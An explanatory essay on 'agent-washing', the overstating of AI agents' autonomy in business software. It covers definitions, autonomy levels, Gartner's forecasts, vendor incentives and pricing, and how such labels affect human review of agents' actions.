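# Agent-washing: how the label "AI agent" affects product design, purchasing and human review

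## What agent-washing is and how autonomy is described

Agent-washing is the practice of marketing software as an "AI agent" when it lacks an agent's abilities, or of overstating how independently and reliably a real agent works. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as other programs, databases and email. Most of the disputed products are business software, bought by companies that hope to hand over some routine work. A company that believes it has bought an agent may decide that nobody needs to check what the software does. But companies may also drop their checks to save money or because the software has improved, so the label's effect is much harder to establish than the vendors' exaggeration.

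Agent-washing is AI washing about autonomy. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) defines AI washing as exaggerating, misrepresenting or falsely claiming AI capabilities for reputational or financial gain. "Washing" comes from "greenwashing", coined in the 1980s for false claims of environmental virtue. Computer scientists have used "agent" in conflicting senses since the 1970s, as *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) recounts. Gartner, a technology advisory firm, was using the term "agent-washing" by June 2025, and securities lawyers had taken it up by March 2026.

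### One invoice, four kinds of software

Suppose a supplier bills a company $12,000 for 120 office chairs, but only 100 arrived, so the company owes $10,000. Four kinds of software could help its accounts clerk, and a vendor could call any of them an "agent".

A chatbot answers in text. A clerk pastes in an invoice and a delivery note, asks whether they match, and reads that twenty chairs are missing. The clerk still has to make any changes to the company's accounts.

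An assistant works inside the accounting program. When the clerk asks, it reads the invoice, fills in a draft entry and flags the shortfall. The clerk still decides what to do about the chairs and presses the button.

Robotic process automation (RPA) repeats fixed, scripted steps across computer programs without deciding anything itself. Here the script opens each attachment, copies the figure from the box marked "total", compares it with the purchase order and schedules a payment if the two match. The order was for 120 chairs, so the totals match and the script schedules a payment of $12,000. A better script would also compare the invoice with the delivery note, find the mismatch and put the invoice in a queue for a person, because it has no steps for resolving a dispute with a supplier.

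An agent starts from a goal, such as paying the month's invoices correctly and on time. If it finds a mismatch in an invoice, it looks up the delivery record and emails the supplier to request a credit note. When the note arrives, it corrects the entry and schedules a payment of $10,000. It may take quite different steps for the next invoice.

The RPA script pays the supplier without supervision, which the chatbot and the assistant never do, but it is not an agent. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish autonomy from agency. They define autonomy as how far developers design a system to operate without its user, and agency as the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on the system's tools. A program that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day without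 supervision. The RPA script does run alone, but a buyer who takes it for an agent wrongly assumes that it can also handle unexpected situations.

Academic definitions distinguish chatbots from agents in roughly the same way as the invoice example. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, expect an agent to have at least some of four properties: it divides decisions between itself and the user, acts in an environment as well as producing text, works through several steps with reasoning in between, and lets the user supervise, interrupt and correct it. They call such products "operationally agentic" and call any product labelled as an agent "marketed-as-agentic". Their collection of 102 marketed-as-agentic products includes some that mainly make recommendations. They recorded marketing claims and did not test the products, so the collection doesn't show what share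 of them qualify as agents.

### What counts as agent-washing

The most quoted definition of agent-washing comes from a June 2025 press release. Gartner (2025) described it as the rebranding of existing products, such as assistants, RPA and chatbots, "without substantial agentic capabilities", and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors in the market were real. A second release that August (Gartner, 2025) used the term more narrowly, for the mistake of referring to AI assistants as agents, which it called a common misconception. The June definition applies to vendors, but the August one applies to anyone who makes this mistake, including buyers, so agent-washing need not be deliberate.

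Gartner (2026) made the complaint more specific in a release on supply chain planning software. It said that most "agentic" features on sale interpreted queries, made recommendations or held a conversation. Autonomous planning would mean that the software generates the plans, picks the best one and executes it with no human intervention, and Gartner thought any vendor promising all of that before 2027 was overstating. *Shelly Palmer's 4 questions sort real AI agents from rebranded chatbots* (Rijo, 2026) reports a similar complaint from Anthony Katsur, who runs the advertising industry's technical standards body, IAB Tech Lab. He described seeing "APIs being relabeled as agents". An API is the connection through which one program sends requests to another.

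All of this concerns products that are not agents, or not yet. *Agent Washing*, a March 2026 memo from the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, defines the term much more broadly. It includes companies that have an agent but overstate its autonomy, its reliability or its effect on the business. It also includes companies that fail to disclose the risks of using an agent, or that present a deployment as more mature, controlled or predictable than it is. The memo is about disclosure law and what companies tell their investors, but its definition works just as well for what vendors tell customers.

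The wider definition is better for thinking about human review. Under Gartner's definition, selling the invoice agent above as an agent is not agent-washing, because it plans, uses tools and acts. But suppose it pays the wrong amount on one invoice in twenty and is advertised as "touchless". It can do far more damage than a chatbot with a misleading name, because it has access to the bank account. Rivka Gewirtz Little, an executive at the identity verification company Socure, made the same point to a reporter for IT Brew's *How to shop for software in the era of agent-washing*. She said that a product may well be an agent and work for two or three parts of a workflow, then produce a terrible result at the part that matters most. A vendor can mislead just as badly by omission, for example by describing every feature of the invoice agent truthfully but not saying that its satisfied customers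 have a person check each payment. Elsayed lists the concealment of risks, human oversight or known failures as a type of AI washing.

### Whether an agent may wait for permission

No standard definition of "agent" exists, so vendors have wide discretion in how they use the word. Lassiter and Bent compare two developers' definitions. OpenAI's describes "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasizes independence from the user. Anthropic's describes AI models that direct their own processes and use of tools, which emphasizes who chooses the steps. Anthropic's own usage also varies. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), its study of how customers use its models, defined an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. The invoice assistant could count as an agent under that definition once it can write to the ledger.

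The disagreement that matters most in practice is over human approval. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), a study of which jobs agents could affect, lists four criteria for an agentic system. The last is that it produces finished work "without human intervention at intermediate steps". An invoice tool that waits for the clerk's approval before it pays doesn't meet this criterion. Singapore's official framework of January 2026, as Computer Weekly reported it, is looser. It describes agentic systems as able to plan over multiple steps and do things like process payments without direct human intervention, but leaves open whether they should.

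Vendors of marketing software split the same way. Klaviyo's definition includes human sign-off, while Amazon's guide omits it. Rijo's article is about an essay by Shelly Palmer, a media professor and consultant, who wrote that "agentic marketing" currently "means whatever the vendor selling it needs it to mean". Palmer suggests asking a vendor who decides the steps, who approves the actions, whether the system learns and whom it works for. The essay doesn't apply these questions to any actual product, but asking who approves the actions is clearly right. If "agent" comes to mean software that needs no approval, a vendor who adds an approval screen will make the product safer but weaken its claim to the name, which gives vendors a reason to leave the screen out.

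### Five levels of autonomy

A scale avoids some of this trouble because it describes what is left for the user to do, rather than whether a product is an agent. Feng and colleagues define five levels, each named after the user's role. The table shows the invoice agent at each level, with the same AI model and tools throughout.

| Level | User's role | What happens to the chair invoice | Controls the level requires |
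|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk runs the process and calls on the agent to find the delivery record or draft an email | The user does the planning; the agent acts only on request or after approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Clerk and agent divide the work; the clerk can edit the agent's entry or take over the dispute | Handover in both directions; a shared view of progress |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent handles the dispute and asks the clerk whether this supplier often delivers in two loads; the clerk can request changes | Ways to gather detailed feedback, beyond a yes or no |
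| 4 | Approver | The agent settles the dispute and stops before paying, because the company requires approval above $5,000 | Approval for consequential actions, under conditions the user can set |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays $10,000; the clerk can read about it in the log | An emergency off switch |

Level 4 is the highest level with a review step, a point in a workflow where a person must check or approve the system's output before it takes effect. At level 5, the clerk can shut down the whole system but cannot hold back an individual payment.

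Level 4 can involve less human review than it appears to in the table. If the company raises its limit from $5,000 to $50,000, the chair invoice goes through unseen, although the product is still an approver-level agent and the vendor can truthfully call it one. Even if the limit stays at $5,000, the clerk, with three hundred approvals to get through, may stop reading them. Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping as an open problem at level 4 and do not offer a solution.

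The scale also differs from Gartner's definition of an agent. Feng and colleagues place Microsoft Copilot, as of June 2025, at level 1 on a scale for AI agents. Gartner calls software that depends on human input an assistant, and a vendor who sold it as an agent would be agent-washing. I don't think it matters much who is right, because a buyer can check a claim like "Level 4, with approval above $5,000" in an afternoon but can't do the same with "agentic".

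### Autonomy is a choice

Feng and colleagues argue that a more capable agent is not necessarily more autonomous. A developer can choose the level of autonomy even when the agent's abilities and environment stay the same. For example, the developer can have a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a mediocre one run alone on simple, well-defined tasks. They conclude that benchmark scores do not measure how autonomous an agent is.

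Customers, as well as developers, can choose how much autonomy an agent has. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the scale to thirty widely used products and found that many span several levels. On enterprise platforms, an employee typically builds the agent by hand, with the software helping at level 1 or 2. Once the company switches the agent on, it often runs at levels 3 to 5, and an incoming email or a database change can trigger it with no person involved. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start on an automatic trigger can run in the background without it. Whether a person reviews the agent's actions can therefore differ between customers using the same product. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and demonstrations and did not test how the agents behave, so their levels partly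 reflect what vendors chose to write down.

Users also affect how much autonomy an agent has. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requires manual approval of each action unless the user changes the setting. Anthropic found that newer users let it approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose past 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for beginners, so they seem to have replaced approving each action with stepping in when needed. Claude Code kept the same label throughout. People gave it more autonomy because they had got used to it or because it had worked well, and anyone who blames a label for the loss of a review step has to rule out these explanations first.

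### Premature autonomy

Premature autonomy means letting a system act without a review step before evidence shows that its errors are rare and cheap enough to go unchecked. If the invoice agent misreads a due date, the company pays a late fee, and it could tolerate a fair number of those. If the agent accepts a fraudster's email about "our new bank details", that one error may cost more than a year of the clerk's time. Gartner's 2026 advice is similar. It recommends starting with high-volume work where mistakes cost little, such as forecasts for products with stable demand, and keeping agents away from negotiations between companies for now.

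Under this definition, whether autonomy is premature depends on what the company knew when it removed the review step. A company that stops checking payments without any record of the error rate has acted prematurely, even if nothing goes wrong. High autonomy is not premature if evidence supports it. For example, a level 5 agent that has matched a clerk's decisions on fifty thousand small invoices may be ready to run alone, but only on small invoices.

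The opposite mistake is to keep checking work that no longer needs it. Anthropic thinks this is more common, at least among its own customers. It describes a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no jumps when new models came out. This evidence deserves some weight, but Anthropic sells the agent, and the data on how long agents work alone are about programming, where users can usually undo a bad change, which is harder to do with a payment.

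### How a product that does too little can get too little supervision

Often the worst result of agent-washing is probably that a company wastes its money. A chatbot sold as an "agent" can't pay anybody, so agent-washing seems as if it should make premature autonomy less likely. But the danger depends on how reliable a product is compared with how closely people watch it, and a label can change how closely people watch without changing the product. It might do this in three ways.

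A buyer who believes a weak tool is an agent may stop supervising it. The company that buys the invoice assistant makes this mistake and sets its draft entries to post automatically. The assistant reads invoices well but was not designed to follow up on missing chairs, so $12,000 is posted to the ledger and then paid to the supplier. People do misjudge what they have to do when using these products. Shome and colleagues watched 31 people use two real agents and found that the agents' capabilities did not match what users expected. According to Lassiter and Bent's account of the study, some users misunderstood when they had to take over. However, every participant knew the products as agents, so the study cannot separate the effect of the word from the effect of unfamiliar software. Singapore's regulator, in the framework covered by Fintech News Singapore, warns of automation bias, where users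 over-trust a system because it has worked reliably in the past. Over-trust can therefore come from a period of good performance as easily as from marketing.

The vendor may add real autonomy to match its claims. For example, customers who paid for an agent may ask why they still have to click "approve", a rival may advertise payments with no clicks, and the vendor's next release may then pay invoices by itself. The product would no longer be agent-washed in Gartner's sense, but it would be riskier. Vendors do face pressure to offer agents. In August 2025, Gartner told software executives that they had three to six months to settle a strategy for agents or risk falling behind. Debevoise describes similar pressure on companies to say that they have deployed agents with measurable results. However, models have also improved a great deal in the meantime, and some of these vendors would have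 added the feature whatever they called the product.

The buyer's plan may also fix staffing cuts before anyone has tested the tool. The finance department reads that an agent will process invoices, so it budgets for one clerk instead of four from January. The tool arrives in March and needs a person for every third invoice. By then, the one remaining clerk can't check them all and approves whatever appears on the screen, though nobody decided to trust the software. I find this route the most worrying because good information about the product comes too late to matter. It is also the route where it is easiest to blame the label too much. A company that already wanted to cut three clerks would have found some reason to do so, although buying an agent sounds more acceptable than most.

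For agent-washing to have caused an error that nobody caught, then, a whole chain has to hold:

1. A vendor describes a product as more autonomous or more reliable than it is.
2. The buyer believes the description and buys, configures or budgets accordingly, or the vendor changes the product to fit.
3. The product, working alone, makes more errors or costlier ones than the description implied.
4. The buyer removes the review step, or leaves too few people to carry it out.
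5. An error that a reviewer would have caught takes effect, and costs the company or someone else.

A company can believe a brochure and still cut its reviewers for unrelated reasons, so documenting every link doesn't prove that the label caused the cuts. The label is to blame only to the extent that the same company would have kept someone checking if it had been offered the same software at the same price as an "invoice assistant". Hardly anyone gets to observe that comparison in business software. Research on cars comes closer, because researchers have studied how the names of driver-assistance systems affect what people think they can safely stop doing. They use the term "autonowashing" for misleading claims about how much supervision such a car needs.

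## Why vendors relabel products as agents, and how it changes what they build

The chain above starts with a vendor who describes a product as more autonomous than it is. Suppose this vendor makes the invoice assistant and its customers are happy, but a large prospect has told the sales team that it will look only at "agentic" products. The company could spend a year building software that follows up on missing chairs, or it could rename the assistant this week. Renaming takes little work, few buyers can tell the difference before they sign, and rivals may have done it already.

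### A word that each vendor defines

Rijo reports that Shelly Palmer's essay on "agentic marketing" names seven marketing platforms with conflicting definitions of the term. Salesforce describes autonomous agents that plan, create, personalize and optimize campaigns. Adobe sells a "reasoning layer" that puts single-purpose agents in sequence. HubSpot's agents plan, create and measure in a loop. In Bloomreach's definition, the customer gives the system "a goal instead of a script".

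A buyer can't rank these products by their definitions, because the definitions describe different things. Salesforce lists tasks, Adobe describes how the parts of its software fit together, and Bloomreach describes how the customer gives instructions. A product could fit all three definitions whether it holds every email until a marketer approves it or sends every email without review.

Amazon's advertising business has stretched the word "agent". In November 2025, Amazon Ads introduced an "AI agent" that works alongside advertisers, adjusts the pace of spending across hundreds of campaigns and writes database queries (*Boost advertising efficiency with Ads Agent*, 2025). To help choose an audience, the software makes recommendations, which the advertiser reviews, refines and applies. The market research firm EMARKETER, in *Amazon's full-funnel, AI-powered ad solutions give brands a leg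 up*, called Ads Agent an assistant and described a companion product, Creative Agent, as an AI-powered rebrand of Amazon's Creative Studio.

According to Palmer, Amazon renamed its unified advertising platform Amazon Ads Agent in September 2026. Ten months earlier, the name had applied to only one helper. Ads Agent could build a campaign's structure from an uploaded plan, which makes it an agent under Anthropic's broad definition, so the rename isn't simply agent-washing. But advertisers can't tell from the new name which budget changes now go through without approval.

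### Why the label pays

In a sales demonstration, the invoice assistant and the invoice agent may look the same, because both can turn a tidy invoice into a correct entry. They behave differently when twenty chairs are missing, but the vendor chooses which invoices to show. Philip Carter, who leads AI research at the analyst firm IDC, told IT Brew that the number of options and pricing models overwhelms some buyers, and that vendors add to the confusion with terms such as "agent swarms", "headless agents" and "ambient agents". Rory O'Brien of the software company Tonkean recommended asking existing customers about the exact task in question. This is good advice, although vendors usually choose which customers a buyer can talk to.

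Companies have also set aside a lot of money for AI. Mueller (2026), in *Agentic AI Washing Is Real*, a report for the advisory firm Constellation Research, wrote that vendors of every kind wanted part of the AI budget, and that in 2024 and 2025 companies had funded it partly by taking money from critical budgets such as cybersecurity. A vendor that sells an invoice tool as accounting software competes for the finance department's money, but can also compete for the AI budget by calling the tool an agent. Gartner (2026) forecast in May that spending on AI agent software would rise from $86.4 billion in 2025 to $206.5 billion in 2026 and $376.3 billion in 2027.

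Investors also add pressure. Salesforce and Oracle have put billions into agents in the hope of better margins, according to Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025), and a company that has spent that much needs to show that customers are buying agents. Smaller firms are under pressure to survive. Gartner (2025) predicted in October that "hype and fear of missing out" would give way to consolidation, in which "undifferentiated" AI companies and their investors would lose and rich incumbents would buy the promising ones. Start-ups that expect this have good reason to present themselves as promising.

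Competition then makes the label hard to refuse. *Gartner's Grift Is About To Unravel*, an essay on the blog DX Tips, describes how this happened with "composable", a word for software assembled from interchangeable parts. After a Gartner analyst promoted the idea, start-ups put the word on their websites to appear in searches and rankings, which made their competitors feel they needed it too. The essay is a polemic, but the same logic applies to "agent". If a buyer shortlists only "agents", a vendor that accurately calls its product an assistant doesn't get a meeting. Once every vendor on the shortlist uses the word, it no longer sets anyone apart, so vendors move on to stronger words such as "autonomous" or "touchless".

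Some renamed products are accurately labeled, because the vendor has put a better model into them and given it tools. Mueller distinguishes vendors who use marketing to hide a lack of results from those who use it to gain time until they have something to deliver. The second group uses the label to promise next year's product, so it can affect what they build.

### Gartner's June 2025 figures

Journalists and consultants who write about agent-washing keep returning to one press release, which Gartner issued on June 25, 2025. Besides the estimate of about 130 real vendors among thousands, it made three forecasts:

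- Companies will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, because of escalating costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls.
- By 2028, 33% of enterprise software applications will include agentic AI, up from less than 1% in 2024.
- By 2028, agents will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously, up from none in 2024.

Anushree Verma, the Gartner analyst quoted in the release, said that most projects were early experiments "driven by hype" and often misapplied. Verma thought that models at the time weren't mature enough to pursue complex business goals on their own, and that many of the uses vendors called agentic didn't need an agent. Verma advised companies to use agents for tasks that call for decisions, ordinary automation for routine workflows and assistants for simple retrieval. The release still described the technology as a leap forward.

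The only data in the release come from a poll of 3,412 people who attended a Gartner webinar in January 2025. Of these, 19% said their organization had invested significantly in agentic AI, 42% had invested conservatively, 8% had invested nothing, and 31% were waiting or unsure. The poll measured investment among people interested enough to attend, so it can't be used to count vendors or estimate a cancellation rate.

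Gartner gave no list of the 130 vendors, no test that they had passed and no exact total. If "thousands" means between 2,000 and 5,000, then genuine agent vendors make up between 6.5% and 2.6% of the total. The count also depends on the definition of an agent, and a looser one, such as Anthropic's, would include many more vendors. The Stack's *Agentic froth not earned, warns Gartner* traces the figures to "Avoid Agentic AI Failure", a Gartner report available to the company's clients. ITPro's *The tech industry is becoming swamped with agentic AI solutions* changed the 130 vendors to 130 products, although one vendor can sell several.

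The 40% forecast is weaker evidence of agent-washing than it may seem. None of Gartner's three reasons for the cancellations was that the product was fake, and a company may well cancel a project with a genuine agent because it costs too much. Gartner didn't say how often companies cancel other software projects, so the release doesn't show whether 40% is unusually high. Many of the projects were also pilots, and a company that ends a cheap pilot after learning that the tool doesn't suit it has spent its money sensibly.

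### How the forecasts stand in late 2026

Gartner has since added other forecasts, some of which overlap with the first ones. The table covers those that concern agents in companies.

| Date | Forecast | Due | What would count towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Over 40% of agentic AI projects cancelled | End of 2027 | Any cancelled project, whether the agent was real or not |
| June 2025 | 33% of enterprise applications include agentic AI | 2028 | An agent feature in the application, used or unused |
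| June 2025 | 15% of day-to-day work decisions made by agents | 2028 | Unclear, as the release does not define a decision |
| August 2025 | 40% of enterprise applications include task-specific agents | End of 2026 | As for the 33% forecast, but for "task-specific" agents |
| April 2026 | Over half of enterprises stop paying for assistants | 2028 | A change in what companies buy |
| May 2026 | 40% of enterprises demote or decommission autonomous agents | 2027 | An agent withdrawn or given less autonomy after an incident |

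Gartner hasn't changed the cancellation forecast, which has another year to run. The journalist Katsumi Tanaka (2026), reporting in Japanese on a Gartner event, quotes the analyst Hironori Hayashi repeating it on August 26, 2026, with the same three reasons. Hayashi added that vendors were moving from fixed fees to charges based on use, which can push costs well above a customer's budget.

In June 2025, Gartner predicted that 33% of enterprise applications would include agentic AI by 2028. Two months later, it predicted that 40% would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026. The two categories may differ, but in the August release Gartner loosely describes the step up from an assistant as "adding task specialization capabilities". A vendor could argue that the invoice assistant qualifies because it only handles invoices. Relabelling could therefore help the forecast come true, if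 whoever counts the agents accepts the vendors' descriptions.

Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* cites a survey in which 17% of organizations had deployed agents and more than 60% expected to within two years. It puts agentic AI at the "Peak of Inflated Expectations", the point on Gartner's standard curve where enthusiasm is furthest ahead of results, and describes fully autonomous agents as not ready for most business uses. In an earlier survey of 360 IT leaders, Gartner (2025) found that 75% were piloting, deploying or already using "some form of AI agents". Pilots explain part of the gap between 17% and 75%, but the phrase "some form of" is also broad enough for respondents to include products that a stricter definition would exclude.

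Estimates of the market for agents are also inconsistent. In August 2025, Gartner estimated that agentic AI made up 2% of that year's revenue from enterprise application software. In its best case, the share would reach 30%, or more than $450 billion, by 2035, which implies a total market of about $1.5 trillion. In May 2026, Gartner put 2025 spending on AI agent software at $86.4 billion. If that were 2% of enterprise application revenue, the total for 2025 would be $4.3 trillion, nearly three times the total implied for 2035, so the later estimate must cover a much wider range of products. The Stack quotes a Bank of America forecast of $155 billion for agentic AI by 2030, an amount that Gartner expects spending to exceed in 2026.

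The forecast most relevant to human review came on May 26, when Gartner (2026) predicted that 40% of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because they would discover gaps in their controls only after an incident. Demoting an agent means giving it less freedom, for example by restoring an approval step. That would be premature autonomy, as defined above, followed by a correction. But Gartner blames companies for applying the same controls to every agent, whatever its autonomy, and doesn't mention labels. The 40% also refers to companies rather than agents, so a firm that demotes one agent out of fifty might count.

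### Do analysts feed the hype they warn about?

Gartner advises both the companies that buy software and those that sell it, so critics can reasonably ask whether it helps create the excitement it complains of. They can point to the order of its statements. In March 2025, according to The Stack, it predicted that agents would resolve 80% of common customer service issues by 2029. In June it called most agentic projects hype. In August it gave software executives three to six months to settle a strategy for agents. That is enough time for a vendor to choose a strategy or rename a product, but hardly enough to rebuild an accounting system. Six weeks after setting that deadline, Gartner announced that the supply of agents exceeded demand.

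Research on other software markets supports part of the criticism. *Figuring out IT markets* (Pollock, Williams and D'Adderio, 2022) studied the three biggest analyst firms and found that they promote the market categories their clients find valuable, then adjust or drop those that no longer attract attention. Rory Duncan, who used to work at IDC, described "a real push for analysts to come up with the new category" in an account of a later study by the University of Edinburgh Business School (2024). New categories also arise partly because of the Magic Quadrant, Gartner's best-known product, which ranks the vendors in a market on a chart. The chart becomes unreadable with more than about 25 vendors, so a crowded category tends to split. *The "Prosthetic" Markets of the Digital Economy* even argues that some important software markets exist because analysts needed to get around this limit.

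Vendors also use analysts' reports as advertising. Gartner licenses reprints of its research, and the software company Hyland's *2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle™ for Agentic AI* page offers a free copy alongside the statement that 42% of organizations plan to deploy agents within twelve months. OneReach.ai, which sells agents, offers the same report next to its own article, *What AI Agent Washing Looks Like and How to Navigate Past It*. Warning buyers about agent-washing helps a vendor promote its own products as real agents. Salesforce hosts a licensed copy of Futurum's *Agentic AI Platforms for Enterprise* (2025). Oracle hosts a buyers' guide in which another firm, ISG, evaluated 32 providers of agents and named Oracle among the top three. Vendors distribute the rankings they do well in, so a buyer who relies on free copies gets a flattering selection, though this doesn't show that anyone paid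 for a good score.

A report on a single vendor calls for similar caution. Mueller's *Agentic AI Washing*, which Constellation published in September 2026, rates three Oracle database products against the firm's checklist for agentic AI washing. Constellation charges $2,350 for a single report and sells advice to technology providers as well as buyers, so a reader should ask whether Oracle is a client. Mueller had already praised Oracle's work on agents in *The Oracle Database Now Runs Agents on Its Business Data*. Two of the three products have "Autonomous" in their names. Oracle has long used that word for a database that tunes and patches itself, which is useful but different from pursuing a customer's goal. A buyer would have to see the checklist answers to know which of these abilities Constellation checked.

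Gartner's policy, as described in *How Gartner Experts Work With Vendors*, is to treat vendors equally whether or not they are clients, and it forbids its analysts to coach vendors on how to improve their position in its rankings. This addresses the suspicion that vendors can buy a good ranking, but not the complaint that a firm selling advice about agents earns more when everyone is anxious about them. Still, Gartner's hopeful and gloomy forecasts can both be right, since many projects fail in growing markets, and no vendor would have chosen to publicize the figure of 130. Analysts probably made the term spread faster and further, but they didn't have to create the demand for it, because OpenAI and Anthropic were promoting agents for their own reasons.

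Gartner's own use of the term has also changed. In August 2025, it wrote that calling assistants agents was agent-washing. In its governance release of May 2026, Gartner sorts AI agents into four levels, and the lowest two are assistants by the August 2025 standard. "Observe agents", the lowest level, can only read data and show results to the person who asked, such as a summary of a document. "Advise agents", one level up, draft and recommend while people carry out every action. The levels are useful because they state what the software may do, but vendors can now cite Gartner to call a summarizing tool an agent.

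### From the label to the roadmap

On May 20, 2026, Gartner warned that many supply chain planning products don't "independently re-sequence objectives, negotiate trade-offs or adapt execution logic". This warning is more useful than the figure of 130 because it lists the missing abilities. If a factory runs short of steel, a planner might decide that on-time delivery matters more than low stock that week, weigh the price of air freight against a late penalty, and change how orders go out. A product that only forecasts the shortage and suggests an order leaves all this to the planner. Jan Snoeckx, the analyst who presented the warning in a talk, named no vendors and gave no test results, but a buyer could test for each ability in a trial.

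Snoeckx also warned that agents retrofitted to old software can tie a customer to an inflexible product for years. The label starts to affect development here because a vendor who has sold an old planning program as an agent must either hope that customers accept it as it is or give it more power to act.

Seven weeks earlier, Gartner had advised vendors to do the second. Gartner (2026) predicted in April that by 2028 over half of enterprises would stop paying for assistants such as copilots and would prefer platforms that "commit to workflow results". The distinguishing feature of these platforms would be delegated authority, meaning permission to trigger actions across a company's systems within set policies. Gartner also predicted that margins would shrink by up to 80% by 2030 at software companies that only add AI to old applications. It expected the change to come first in "approval-heavy"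 workflows, where the software would take over decisions that now wait for a person. The release mentions audit trails and people who supervise the results, but a product manager who reads it will still conclude that the approval screen has no future.

The large vendors had already started offering agents. In autumn 2024, Salesforce put its assistant, Einstein Copilot, under the new name Agentforce. Microsoft announced that October that customers would soon be able to build autonomous agents in Copilot Studio. An event such as an incoming email can start these agents without anyone typing a request. In January 2025, ServiceNow, whose software runs company help desks, announced that it would offer customers on its Pro Plus and Enterprise Plus plans a set of agents and a system to coordinate them.

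These announcements show when the products changed, but not whether the label caused the changes. Showing that would require something like an internal memo about living up to the word "agent", or a vendor that stopped requiring approval by default soon after a rebrand while keeping the same model. Amazon's name change in September 2026 is not enough, because renaming a platform does not show that the permissions inside it changed.

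Charging more for autonomy probably matters more than the name. If the invoice software's basic plan drafts entries and its premium plan pays invoices, the vendor's salespeople earn more by recommending less review. The customer's finance director, having paid for the premium plan, will want it used. Both have these incentives regardless of whether they think the software is ready.

### Charging for each resolved case

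Some vendors charge for the work an agent does instead of for access. Intercom, a customer service software company, introduced its Fin agent in 2023 at $0.99 per customer question resolved. Salesforce launched Agentforce in October 2024 at $2 per conversation, and added a $0.10-per-action option in May 2025. The pricing unit matters for human review because it determines what the vendor loses when the agent passes a case to a person.

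| The customer pays for | What the vendor loses if the agent hands a case to a person |
|---|---|
| Each employee with access | Nothing, and it loses a fee if the customer cuts a clerk |
| Each conversation | Nothing, once the conversation has started |
| Each action | The fees for the steps the agent would have taken next |
| Each resolved case | The whole fee |

Suppose the invoice agent's vendor charges $1 for every invoice the agent settles without a person. The agent handles 10,000 invoices a month and has high confidence on 8,000. It would get one in ten of the other 2,000 wrong, at an average loss of $50 per error. A clerk could settle those 2,000 correctly for $2 each.

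If the agent hands all 2,000 to the clerk, the customer pays $4,000 for the clerk's time and the vendor earns nothing from them. If the agent settles them itself, the customer pays the vendor $2,000 and loses $10,000 on 200 wrong payments. Handing them over therefore saves the customer $8,000 but loses the vendor $2,000 in fees. The vendor sets the confidence threshold above which the agent acts alone.

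Refunds don't solve this. A vendor that returns the fee for every wrong payment still earns $1,800 on the doubtful invoices, but earns nothing if it hands them over. Handing them over would be more profitable only if the vendor had to pay the customer more than $9 for each wrong payment, on top of the refund. A contract with such a penalty would protect the customer better than a promise of accuracy, if someone finds the errors.

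The definition of a resolved case can also hide errors. Intercom has counted a question as resolved when the customer either confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. The resolved count can therefore include customers who gave up in frustration.

Charging for results does, however, discourage the kind of agent-washing that Gartner described in June 2025. A vendor paid by the result earns nothing from a product that resolves nothing, whereas one paid by the seat can sell a useless chatbot as an agent and collect its fee all year. But charging for results also rewards vendors for letting a fairly good agent act on cases that it should leave alone. Vendors still want customers to renew, and 200 wrong payments a month would put that at risk. How strongly the fee affects vendors' settings is unknown, since a price list shows the incentive but not whether any engineer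 lowered a threshold because of it.

### Going back to fixed rules

Some product changes have instead reduced how much the AI model decides. In October 2025, Salesforce announced Agent Script, which lets a customer write steps that an Agentforce agent must follow in a fixed order and leave the rest to the AI model. With a tool like this, the company in the invoice example could require the delivery note to match before any payment is sent, however persuasive the supplier's email. Gartner likewise recommended ordinary automation for routine work in both 2025 and 2026.

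Replacing an agent's decisions with fixed steps makes it more predictable but less like an agent. If the vendor scripts the payment, then the dispute, and finally the emails to suppliers, it will have rebuilt something close to RPA, with an AI model to read the documents. That may be the best product for the job. But the vendor can still sell it as an agent, and buyers won't learn from that label that the most reliable parts are the ones where the software makes no decisions.

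## What the label does to buyers and purchasing

In experiments, renaming an assistant as an agent mostly doesn't help sell it to ordinary buyers, although vendors who do this expect it to. Companies, however, buy software through boards, budgets, tenders and trials, and the label can affect all of these even if it persuades nobody.

### Three ways to describe the same product

Macdonald (2026), in *Your customers don’t just want an agent. They want agents*, reports an experiment by Irrational Labs, a consultancy that applies behavioral science to product design. Each of 1,014 US software buyers saw one marketing page for a real AI product for small businesses, either a calendar service, a social media toolkit or an accounting program. Each product's page came in three versions with the same features and design. One never used the word "agent", one presented the product as a single agent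 that could do several jobs, and one presented it as a team of agents with a job each. The buyers then said whether they would buy the product, what they would pay per month, and how helpful, easy to use and trustworthy it seemed.

Buyers who read "agent" were slightly less willing to buy than those who saw the plain page (p = 0.084). If the word had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 8% of the time, so the safest reading is that it had none. The word also didn't make the product seem more helpful or trustworthy. "Team of agents" beat "agent" by 6.3 percentage points (p = 0.022). Macdonald suggests that this is an "unpacking effect", in which people value something more when they see its parts listed.

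The 6.3-point gap is between the two agent wordings, and part of it exists because "agent" did worse than the plain page. "Team of agents" beat the plain page by less than 6.3 points, and that difference was not statistically significant. A common correction for comparing three pairs of wordings also lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, so the p-value of 0.022 would no longer be significant. Irrational Labs sells advice on product wording, and Metronome, a billing software company, sponsored the newsletter that published the results. Neither had an obvious reason to want "agent" to fail, though a surprising result is good publicity for a consultancy.

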